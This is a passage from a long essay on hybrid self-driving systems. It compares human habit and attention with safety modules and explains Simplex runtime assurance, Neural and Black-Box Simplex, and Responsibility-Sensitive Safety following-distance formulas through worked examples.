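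This dispute concerns how well people can build an AI and does not settle how its parts should fit together. The point about small corrections is more useful for judging hybrids. Lane keeping suits habit because the driver sees each error immediately and can usually correct it. Another commenter noted that designers refined the car over many versions to suit human abilities. Some of the reliability of practised driving therefore comes from the car and the road. A narrow module is likewise more reliable when its designers restrict it to suitable roads and weather.

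The post also contains a reason to doubt that driving is mostly automatic. Its writer points out that people can do nearly all normal tasks after a couple of drinks, but cannot drive safely. Schneider and colleagues expected drugs and fatigue to harm controlled processing much more than automatic processing. If they were right, the danger of drunk driving suggests that even ordinary trips involve a fair amount of controlled processing. The writer's explanation was slower reflexes, and both explanations could be true.

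### Where practised driving goes wrong

Many drivers have set out for a shop and found themselves on the way home. Norman and Shallice call this a capture error, in which a frequent routine replaces a similar but rarer one. In one of their examples, a man went to his garage to drive to work and stopped to put on his gardening boots and jacket.

Their model shows how it could happen at a junction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar sight of the junction gives an activation of 7 to turning right for home and 4 to turning left for the shop. Attention adds 5 to the left turn, which wins by 9 to 7. If the driver starts thinking about work just before the junction, the extra 5 disappears and the car goes right. The driver's narrow skills of steering, signalling and braking may all work perfectly the whole way without getting the driver to the shop. A machine can avoid this particular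 error quite easily because it can store a destination without continued attention. An advising hybrid would still have a similar problem if its driving module returned to default behaviour whenever the general system's advice arrived late.

Missing a hazard during a conversation has a different cause. Dehaene and colleagues review experiments in which becoming conscious of one item delays or prevents the perception of another that comes soon after, even when people only have to perceive the first item. A driver who is following a passenger's story may therefore notice a cyclist late, even with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

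Practice can help some signals reach conscious attention when a person is focused on something else. In experiments where people repeated aloud a message playing in one ear, they noticed their own names in the other ear but could not recall the rest of what was said there. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to a lifetime of responding to one's name. A ball rolling into the street might have a similar effect on an experienced driver. But the driver has had no such practice with an unfamiliar hazard, which is the kind that most needs conscious thought.

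A hybrid with separate processors need not have this bottleneck between its parts, since the braking module can respond to a pedestrian while the general system is still interpreting the officer's gesture. But designers who copy the human arrangement closely may copy its faults. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist inspired by Baars, built a machine on workspace principles. Scientific American reports that, like people, it missed information when its attention shifted.

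A driver most resembles a car with a safety module when panic braking. A frightened driver may stamp on the brake before working out what is in the road. One LessWrong commenter described the bored driver on an empty motorway as ready to respond to anything unforeseen only by braking. Having only one response makes it quick, but the driver brakes without allowing for ice or a lorry close behind. Norman and Shallice list danger among the situations that call for deliberate attention, which is slow, so an emergency calls for careful thought when the driver has least time for it. Car makers have partly addressed this with a narrow module, antilock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure many times a second so that a driver who stamps on the pedal can usually still steer.

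### Are there two systems at all?

Some psychologists reject the division itself. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that two-system theories combine several separate distinctions, namely whether a mental process is conscious, intended, controllable or effortful. These theories imply that the four properties occur together or not at all, and Melnikoff and Bargh argued that there is little evidence for this. An experienced driver changes gear with little effort or awareness, but does it on purpose and can stop halfway.

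Other work gives them some support. Norman and Shallice had already separated several meanings of "automatic", and their model has three modes of control. In *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, Anderson (2018) reviews evidence that some apparently goal-directed processes may be less voluntary than psychologists have assumed. One of Schneider and Shiffrin's signs of automatic detection is that search takes no longer as items are added to the display. Other experimenters obtained this result without training participants for long, and suspected that a design flaw in the original experiments had produced the difference between automatic and controlled search.

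Gordon Pennycook and colleagues defended the division in a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh the same year, arguing that a theory can define its two types by a single property and treat the rest as properties that often accompany it. Schneider and colleagues had taken a similar position in 1982, when they suggested defining automatic processing by its capacity limits and by how far a person can control it. They also assumed that essentially every task mixes automatic and controlled processes, and applied the labels only to components of a task.

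The reply saves a modest version of the theory, but that version is less helpful to someone designing a car. If speed, low effort and resistance to interference can occur separately in people, they can in software too. A designer who calls a module "System 1" still has to show separately that it is fast enough, that it works when the general system is busy, and that it gives the right answer.

### Why a habit is a poor model for a safety module

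People acquire habits by repetition, without any equivalent of the proofs that engineers can sometimes give for a small controller. A habit can be good enough for most purposes and still fail often. After 1,500 trials, Shiffrin and Schneider's participants were missing about one target in ten, whereas the safety module in the earlier arithmetic missed one dangerous proposal in a thousand. The letter task was deliberately difficult, so the gap is weak evidence of how often drivers fail, but the result does show that a thoroughly automatic process can be unreliable. The comparison with habit fits best for a trained module, such as a pedestrian detector that has learned from millions of images, and engineers can prove least about that kind of module.

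Automatic processing also gives poor warning of its own limits. Dehaene and colleagues treat self-monitoring, the ability to tell whether one knows something or has made a mistake, as separate from the processing it monitors. In an experiment they describe, bright moving dots shown to one eye kept people from seeing paler dots shown to the other. The unseen dots helped people judge which way a later set of dots was moving, but did not affect their confidence in their answers. The separation is not complete, because some self-monitoring occurs without awareness.

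A driver who takes the wrong turning out of habit likewise feels no warning at the junction. The commenter who said that attention escalates when something unusual happens was therefore relying on a step that can fail without the driver noticing. A hybrid that relies on its narrow module to signal a problem has the same weakness, unless engineers give the module an explicit test for situations it can't handle.

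The most important difference is which part prevails when the two conflict. In a person, deliberate thought usually overrides habit, but when a simple module checks a general reasoning system, the module overrides the system.

| Pair | Simple, fast part | Complex, slow part | Which prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, in Norman and Shallice's model | Learned routines | Supervisory attention | Usually attention, but a strong habit can win |
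| A startled driver | The urge to brake | Deliberate thought | The urge, for the first moments |
| Advising arrangement | Driving module | General system | The driving module |
| Checking arrangement | Safety module | General system | The safety module |

Norman and Shallice thought that judgments under deliberate control are generally better than those produced by habit alone, which is a good reason for people to let thought override habit. The designer of a checking arrangement assumes the opposite, at least about collisions, because the first premise is that the general system makes errors that matter. They can both be right, since a driver's judgment may deserve more trust than a vision-language model's. But in that case, the success of human drivers is not evidence that the checking arrangement works. At the crossing, a person feels the urge to stop at the red light, understands the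 wave and drives on, which a car with a rule against entering on red cannot do.

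## How a simple controller can keep a complex one safe

A checking arrangement makes sense only if engineers can make the safety module reliable for its one job at limited cost (premise 2). The best evidence that they can comes from control engineering, where researchers have paired simple controllers with complex ones since the 1990s.

### Using a sorter that nobody has verified

The idea is easiest to see in software that controls no machine. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha imagines engineers who have two programs that sort a list. One is bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. It is slow but short enough to prove correct. The other is much faster but too complicated to verify. The list must be sorted correctly, while speed is only desirable.

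Sha's design runs the fast program first. The program can move items around but cannot change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. A timer, set from the program's expected speed, stops it if it takes too long. If the program runs out of time or its list fails the check, bubble sort sorts the items instead.

The ban on changing items matters as much as the check, because without the ban a faulty program could replace every number with zero and still produce a list in order.

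The check also has to be fast. For a list of a million items, on a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second, bubble sort could take about eight minutes, while a fast program would take about a fiftieth of a second and the check about a thousandth. Users therefore get a correct answer either way, at nearly the full speed of the fast program when it works and after a little over eight minutes when it doesn't. Sha notes that the proof covers every fast sorter, including a person who sorts the list by hand.

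The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, turn the example into an exam question. Joe, a student, is sure he can write bubble sort correctly but has only a 50 per cent chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe submits quick sort alone, he is equally likely to get an A or an F. If his program also checks quick sort's output and uses bubble sort when that output is wrong, he gets an A or a B.

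Sorting suits this method unusually well for three reasons that don't apply to a moving car: everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, checking one is far easier than producing one, and nothing is harmed while bubble sort runs.

### Judging the next state instead of the command

Suppose a driving system commands two degrees of left steering. No quick test can show that this command is correct, because the correct command depends on where the car is going, what other drivers are about to do, and which of several reasonable paths the system has chosen.

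Sha's solution is to check whether a command is safe rather than whether it is correct. One of his examples is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Only the patient feels the pain, so nobody can check, even with an instrument, whether a request is justified. The pump can still be safe if it blocks any dose that would endanger the patient.

The Simplex architecture applies this reasoning to its two controllers, the complex, unverified one and the simple, verified one. A decision rule chooses between them with the help of a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to keep the machine safe. The machine starts inside that region, and each control cycle then goes as follows:

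1. The complex controller reads the state of the machine and proposes a command.
2. The decision rule uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the command would lead to by the end of the cycle.
3. If the predicted state lies inside the recovery region, the machine carries out the command.
4. If it lies outside, the rule discards the command and the simple controller takes over.

The machine therefore starts every cycle in a state that the simple controller can handle. This holds however bad the complex controller's proposals are, because the rule blocks any proposal that would take the machine out of the region. The rule still allows a poor command that keeps the machine inside the region, giving it what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

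The engineers do not need to know how the complex controller works, so Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) treat it as a black box in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. The controller's complexity does not affect how much work it takes to build their switching rule. A company could replace a small neural network with a very large one and keep the same proof. This is control theory's best support for the claim that a hybrid does not need unlimited computing.

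Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. The hardware is protected separately by three parallel channels, each containing three different makes of processor.

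Sha calls the older control laws simple because they have little "residual complexity", meaning few states that engineers still have to check. Even a complicated program can have no residual complexity once engineers have verified it and reused it unchanged. However, the evidence for the 777's older laws is a long service record on a different aircraft, which is weaker than the proof available for bubble sort.

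### Why the switch has to come early

The simple controller has to take over before the machine reaches the limit of what is allowed. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same title, Foo explains why with the example of a car that brakes only just before it hits a wall.

Suppose the car approaches the wall at 50 km/h. Its permitted states are all those in which it has not touched the wall. The simple controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the condition under which such a controller works: the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), must be less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. The car therefore needs about 24 metres at 50 km/h, as before, but only 6 at 25 km/h.

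If the simple controller took over at the limit of the permitted states, it would start braking as the bumper met the wall. If it took over 10 metres from the wall, the car would still hit it at 38 km/h, and from 20 metres, at 21 km/h. At both distances the car is still in a permitted state but already outside the recovery region.

The decision rule must also account for the car's position and speed one cycle later. If the car receives a command every tenth of a second, it travels 1.4 metres between decisions. When the car is 26 metres from the wall, a command to hold its speed would bring it to 24.6 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the rule accepts the command. A command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared would bring it to almost the same place, but it would be moving faster and would need 25.2 metres to stop, so the rule rejects the command. One cycle later, at 24.6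 metres, even holding speed would bring the car too close to stop in time, so the simple controller takes over and stops it half a metre from the wall.

Premise 2 clearly holds in this example. The safety module needs one line of arithmetic, anyone can check it, and it works with any complex controller.

### Fitting a region inside the limits

Most machines have several limits and more quantities to track than speed and distance. Engineers treat each state as a point in a space with one dimension per quantity. Each limit cuts off part of this space along a flat boundary, and what remains is the set of permitted states. With two quantities, the permitted states fill a polygon.

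A car might be required to stay within a metre of the centre of its lane and drift sideways at no more than a metre per second. The permitted combinations of position and sideways velocity form a rectangle. A car that is 0.9 metres left of centre and drifting left at 0.9 metres per second is inside the rectangle, near one corner, but it will cross the position limit in about a tenth of a second, which is too soon for any ordinary steering controller to prevent.

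To find states from which a simple controller can recover the system, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. It behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, which friction drains so that the marble never climbs higher than before and eventually settles at the bottom. The usual choice is V(*x*) = *x*ᵀP*x*, where *x* lists how far each quantity is from its target and P is a table of weights.

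The states with V below a chosen level form an ellipse in two dimensions, or an ellipsoid in more. If the ellipsoid fits inside the permitted states, it can serve as the recovery region. A simple controller that takes over anywhere inside it will keep the machine there and bring it to its target. In the lane example, the ellipse allows the car to be well off centre only if it is hardly drifting, which excludes the corner from which it cannot recover.

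Many ellipsoids may fit, and Foo explains that standard software can find the largest. Even the largest leaves out some states that the simple controller could recover from. An ellipse covers at most 79 per cent of the rectangle around it, and with six quantities an ellipsoid covers at most 8 per cent of the equivalent box. Foo suggests in the slides that this seldom matters, since a simple controller can usually stabilise a machine from a wider range of states than a high-performance one can. But it mattered a good deal for the racing car described below, which uses the full width of the track.

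The method also works best on machines with fairly simple equations of motion. For a chemical plant without a precise model, engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment, which gives them evidence, but not proof, that the fallback works.

### How much simplicity is worth

Sha also used a formula to argue that a simple backup is a better use of money than several complex versions of the same software. In the University of Illinois slides, it reads

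R = exp(−*kCt*/*E*)

where R is the probability that the software runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on developing it, and *k* is a constant. Reliability falls as complexity rises. It improves with effort, but the last few bugs cost the most to find. Because budgets are finite, a team that writes three versions can spend only a third of the effort on each.

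The table sets *kt* to 1, the complexity of the full program to 1 and the total effort to 1. The simple program has a complexity of 0.1.

| How the team spends its effort | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | e⁻¹ | 0.37 |
| Three complex programs that vote | Each scores e⁻³ = 0.05, and two must work | 0.007 |
| Three complex programs tried in turn, with a perfect check | 1 − (1 − 0.05)³ | 0.14 |
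| A complex program backed by a simple one, with a perfect check | 1 − (1 − 0.135)(1 − 0.819) | 0.84 |
| The simple program alone | e⁻⁰·¹ | 0.90 |

These figures are convenient illustrations, not measurements. They assume that the check adds no overhead and never makes a mistake, and that the programs fail independently, which may not be true if they share sensors or designers. Foo reports that Sha considered independent faults and perfect checks hard to achieve in practice. If the check missed one in ten of the complex program's failures, the pair's score would fall from 0.84 to 0.77.

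The simple program on its own scores highest for reliability. With this budget, adding the complex program lowers reliability slightly but provides capabilities that the simple one lacks.

Voting scores low partly because the budget is small. With a hundred times the effort, one complex program scores 0.990 and three voting programs score 0.997. In this model, voting beats a single program whenever that program, built with the whole budget, would be more than about 96 per cent reliable, and safety-critical software usually has to be much more reliable than that. A complex program with a simple backup scores higher still, at 0.99996, but three complex programs with a perfect check now do about as well. At this level, the score therefore depends mainly on having a good check and independent failures. The argument for simplicity then rests more on whether engineers can prove the backup correct,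 which the formula doesn't include.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, once the simple controller took over, it kept control until a person re-enabled the complex one. A car built this way might pull over and end its trip after a single bad command. Phan and colleagues changed this in Neural Simplex, where the complex controller is a neural network that can regain control and learn from its mistakes.

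While the simple controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A training program simulates what each one would have done and penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recovery region. The network gets control back when a simulation predicts no further rejections for some time, or when the machine is far enough inside the region. A poorly chosen rule for returning control may cause frequent switching, but it does not endanger the machine as long as the usual check still applies to every command.

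The researchers tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve fixed obstacles. The simple controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. They then ran the network without any safety module from 1,000 starting points to see what it had learned. Before retraining, it tried to leave the recovery region in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it tried to leave in 8 and reached the target in 970. Ordinary training on three million extra samples helped less.

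They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be taken back once delivered, so the simple controller could only turn off the pump. It had to do so in 250 of the first 400 runs, because the researchers had deliberately given the network too little training. It did not have to intervene in any of the remaining 9,600.

Another of their experiments, in which networks learned to balance a pendulum, shows a risk of training a general system behind a safety module. In one version, a filter replaced each bad command with a safe one and the network learned from the replacement, so it had little chance to learn what its own bad commands would have done. After a million training steps, it still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests. A network penalized for its own bad commands proposed none.

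Retraining reduces the need for the safety module, but these results do not suggest that removing it would be safe. Even with stationary obstacles, the retrained network still issued commands that would have taken the rover out of the recovery region in nearly one run in a hundred.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Many papers on Simplex assume that the simple controller has already been verified. Maderbacher and colleagues object that verification is the hardest part, and that there is no guarantee without it. Premise 2 refers to limited cost, but for some machines a proven fallback is expensive.

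In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed how to do without a proven fallback. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes one command, and a second controller adds a sequence of commands to follow it that should bring the machine to safety, such as steering a car to the side of the road and stopping. The decision rule simulates the entire plan. If the machine would stay safe throughout the plan and could then remain safe forever, as a parked car can, the rule stores the plan and the machine carries out its first command. Otherwise, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

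Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine always stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the decision rule accepts only safe ones. Neither controller has to be correct, because the machine always has a checked plan and the rule can replace it only with another checked plan.

In one test, twelve simulated robots crossed a circle at the same time. The decision rule rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots reached their targets while staying at least 1.724 units apart, against a required 1.7. The researchers then simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying from the edge of a circle towards its centre. The second controller was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had mostly been analysed for two aircraft at a time. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the plan checker, the closest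 approach was 1,602 feet, against a required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The plan checker can also make a safety module less intrusive. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The plan checker let them pass at 1,600 feet and follow straighter paths.

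The design requires more computation during operation instead of a proof beforehand. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. At that rate, a single processor would need about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft, but the system chose a new strategy every two seconds. If checks finished late, the aircraft would follow the stored plan and avoid a collision, but the complex controller would seldom be in control.

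### A larger recovery region, and what it leaves out

Maderbacher and colleagues still relied on proof, but did much of the proving after the machine had started running. Their system begins with a small recovery region. When a command from the complex controller would take the machine outside that region, the system tries to prove that the simple controller could also handle the new state. If the proof succeeds, the region grows, and if it fails, the system can look for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region.

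They tried this with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The region grew quickly in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 new proofs each. On a desktop computer, the initial region for a whole track took about 20 minutes to compute, a new proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check of one command took about 10 milliseconds. Searching for patches was far slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so they recommend doing it before the car is in use.

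In traffic, Simplex needs a fallback controller that can deal with other vehicles. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) proposed one such design, Simplex-Drive, in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. Its complex controller learned to drive by trial and error. The simple one uses velocity obstacles, a method that rules out any speed and direction that would lead to a collision if nearby vehicles kept moving as they were. Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that it was always safe without reducing performance, even when the learned controller strayed towards danger. That result depends partly on how the simulated traffic behaved, because real drivers do not always keep the same speed and direction.

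A proof of safety also covers only what the designers defined as safe. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty orders that endangered nobody but made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste its limited fuel. In 108 runs without a monitor, the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions detected none of these faults, and the rate stayed at 44 per cent. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the rate to 73 per cent.

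The Simplex monitor was reliable for its own task, and premise 2 covers only that. Tsai and Hariri also tried a monitor that had the mission's rules but checked only the car's current state. It detected faults in 41 per cent of runs but did not improve the success rate, because it usually acted after the mission could no longer succeed.

### What the guarantee depends on

The car approaching the wall shows what happens when one of the proof's assumptions is false. In each row of this table, the simple controller should take over when the car, travelling at 50 km/h, is 24.6 metres from the wall.

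| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The car stops half a metre from the wall |
| The road is slippery and the car brakes at 2 m/s², not 4 | It hits the wall at 35 km/h |
| The wall is 2 metres closer than the sensors report | It hits at 12 km/h |
| The simple controller starts half a second late | It hits at 26 km/h |
| The complex controller blocks the switch | It hits at 50 km/h |

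The decision rule predicts the next state from a model, so the proof holds only if the model is correct. In the racing study, Maderbacher and colleagues kept the proofs manageable by letting the car change speed instantly, which removes braking distance. Their method is sound, but a real car could not rely on the study's recovery region.

One remedy is to update the model during the trip. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) describes a speed controller for cars that, in unforeseen conditions, relearns how the vehicle behaves from a short stretch of recent sensor data. The paper reports tests on AutoRally, a research vehicle, and leaves full-size cars for later work.

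The model may also include assumptions about other people. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) deals with these by stacking one Simplex design on another. In one simulated run, a car was pulling over under a fallback that assumed the surrounding traffic would keep steady speeds. When another vehicle broke that assumption by braking, a more basic fallback took over and braked too. Once the other vehicle had finished braking, the first fallback regained control and the car completed its stop. The more basic fallback also needs assumptions, but they are weaker.

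Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have a correct estimate of the machine's full state, and they add a margin for small errors. Their rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, but the simple controller takes over if any obstacle might come within 0.41 metres. A margin can cover errors of known size, but it does not help if the sensors miss an obstacle completely, which is the more serious kind of perception error for a car on the road.

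*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where model cars kept colliding because a camera system sometimes got their positions wrong. Crenshaw improved the system until it reported the cars' positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, and made it report a confidence level for each position. The laboratory's software could then stop any car whose position was in doubt, which was a safe response on a laboratory floor.

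Sha requires the simple controller to run within fixed time limits, and the decision rule has to meet them too. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond check. It travels nearly 14 metres during a one-second proof, so the system has to let the simple controller drive while the proof is running, or do the proof in advance. Fairly thorough checks can be fast enough for small vehicles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) reports on a Simplex design that calculated a model racing car's possible future positions as it drove and eliminated collisions for one of the controllers tested.

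A fault in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one, change the limits it uses or take up its computing time. Sha's sorting design runs the two programs in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. For physical machines, his group was working on building the simple controller into a programmable chip, so that an operating system crash could not stop it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running their unverified controllers on dedicated hardware, with a time limit in case one enters an endless loop and never produces a command.

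## What a safety module can guarantee on the road

The car in the wall example had to avoid one stationary obstacle. On a public road, other drivers may brake, swerve or run into the car, and it cannot prevent every such collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go, and it could rule out this danger only by staying in the car park. So before engineers can make a safety module reliable on the road, as premise 2 requires, they need a weaker definition of "reliable" than "no collisions".

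### A definition of careful driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Intel's driver-assistance company Mobileye, borrowed their definition from the law of negligence. The law imposes a duty of care, which means that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses one interpretation of this duty in mathematics. It has five rules:

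1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

RSS specifies when each kind of encounter becomes dangerous and what each driver must then do, which the paper calls the proper response. A driver who doesn't respond this way is to blame for any crash that follows.

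The main reason to want a proof is that test driving takes too long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours of driving. They expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, and calculated that a company would need to drive roughly 30 billion miles to demonstrate that rate. The company would have to start again after any change to the planning software, whereas a proof about a separate safety module would still hold.

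### Deriving the following distance

The rule about the vehicle in front gives the simplest formula. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. Let the rear car have speed *v*ᵣ, reaction time *ρ*, greatest acceleration *a* and weakest braking *b*. Let the front car have speed *v*𝒻 and hardest braking *B*. Three distances matter:

- While it reacts, the rear car covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and speeds up to *v*ᵣ + *aρ*.
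- While it brakes, it covers another (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*).
- The front car covers *v*𝒻²/(2*B*) before it stops.

The rear car must not use up the gap, so the smallest safe gap is the sum of the first two distances minus the third:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The front car then needs 25 metres to stop, and the required gap depends on how fast the rear car reacts:

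| Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.0 m | 51.0 m | 28.0 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 40.4 m |
| 1 second | 21.0 m | 60.5 m | 56.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 44.0 m | 72.0 m | 91.0 m |

At 72 km/h, drivers who follow the two-second rule leave a gap of 40 metres. A car that reacts in half a second needs about the same, 40.4 metres, so it can fit into ordinary traffic. A car that takes two seconds to react needs more than twice that gap, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the space. If it followed at 40.4 metres, it could still be travelling at about 72 km/h when it hit the stopped car in front, because it would have accelerated for two seconds before braking.

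This is why a slow reasoner cannot be the only component controlling the brakes. When a safety module checks the general system, however, *ρ* is the module's reaction time. The general system can then take two seconds to interpret a police officer's gesture, provided that the module can override it and start braking within half a second.

The check also takes little computation. An RSS module considers each nearby road user separately, calculates the greatest acceleration that is safe with respect to that user, and applies the lowest of these limits. Twenty vehicles therefore need about twenty short calculations, rather than a search through all the ways they might interact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. For example, RSS does not require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that could conflict with the need to brake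 for the car in front.

### What the theorem promises

The proof for the single-lane case starts from the fact that the gap must shrink to the minimum before the rear car can hit the front car. At that moment the rear car begins its proper response, in which it may accelerate at no more than *a* during the reaction time and must then brake at *b* or harder. The formula makes the minimum gap just long enough for this response, so either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without a collision. A stopped car must not set off until the gap is safe, and the same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous moment.

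The full theory adds sideways distances, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. It guarantees that a car will not be to blame for a collision as long as the car correctly measures the positions and speeds of other road users, reacts within *ρ* and can brake at *b*, and the other road users stay within the limits set for them.

Part of this promise is true by definition, since RSS blames only drivers who fail to give the proper response. The more substantial result is a proof that the required responses never contradict one another and that no collisions would occur if everyone gave them. Because a company that adopts RSS controls only its own cars, it is guaranteed only that they won't be to blame for any collisions.

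Others have since checked parts of the theory. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that the rules for driving in line prevent collisions. It also converted the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* showed how RSS fits the Simplex design. When the gap becomes unsafe, the simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response.

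Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the distance formula misses. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at only 4. If the rear car reacts instantly, it stops after 56.25 metres and the front car after 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres in the first two and a half seconds, so it would hit the front car. The formula misses the collision because it compares only where the cars would stop. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the theorem was not false, but an engineer who used the formula for a car with very good brakes could have set a gap too small to prevent a crash. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected version.

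### A hidden pedestrian, an icy road and a driver who brakes too hard

A pedestrian behind a parked van may first come into view 15 metres ahead of a car. If the car takes half a second to react, holds its speed until then, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it was doing 33 km/h or less. At 50 km/h, it would still be doing 41 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

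RSS does not always require the lower speed. A driver who assumed the worst about every hidden spot could never pull out of a side road, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that hidden road users move no faster than some reasonable limit. The car may assume, for example, that a hidden pedestrian will not dash into its path. If one does, the car hits the pedestrian but is not to blame under RSS.

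Ice has a different effect, because it makes an assumption about the car's own braking false. Suppose the car is following at the 40.4 metres calculated earlier, on a patch of ice that limits its braking to 1 metre per second squared. The front car, on a cleared strip of the same road, brakes at 8. The rear car hits it at about 65 km/h and is at fault under RSS, because it braked less hard than the formula assumed. Had the formula used the braking rate on ice, it would have required a gap of 206 metres.

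In the last case, the front driver brakes at 10 metres per second squared, above the assumed limit of 8. The front car stops in 20 metres, and a rear car braking at its weakest permitted rate, 4 metres per second squared, hits it at 23 km/h. Under RSS, the front driver is at fault. The rear car might well avoid the crash, because the fifth rule requires it to do more than the minimum if it can, and a car on a dry road can usually brake harder than 4. This extra braking doesn't help if a boulder falls in front of the front car and stops it almost at once, which is one of Koopman and colleagues' examples.

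RSS can handle the police officer from the opening drive more easily than a module with a rule against entering on red. Under RSS, a green light gives one route priority over another, but a car without priority may still enter the junction if the traffic with priority can keep a safe distance. A module that enforced only RSS would therefore probably let the car follow the officer's wave once the cross traffic had stopped.

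### Who chooses the numbers

The proof works for any values of *a*, *b*, *B* and *ρ*, so someone has to choose them. A car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If its designers set *B* very high for safety, the formula treats every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary. This raises the required gap in the half-second example from 40 metres to 65, and traffic would flow badly. If they set *B* low, more drivers will brake harder than the assumed limit.

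Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this objection, proposing that regulators set these values, which could differ for people and machines or for wet and dry roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. This seems right, and it means that mathematicians can check whether a car stays within the limits but not whether those limits are fair to, for example, a child behind a van.

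Koopman and colleagues doubted that any single set of values would work. The force available for braking depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and the steering, since turning uses some of the grip that could otherwise slow the car. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, they calculated a required gap of about 40 metres if both could brake well and almost 700 metres if only the rear car was on ice. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be safe, but they point out that other road users are unlikely to tolerate a kilometre-long gap on a warm summer day.

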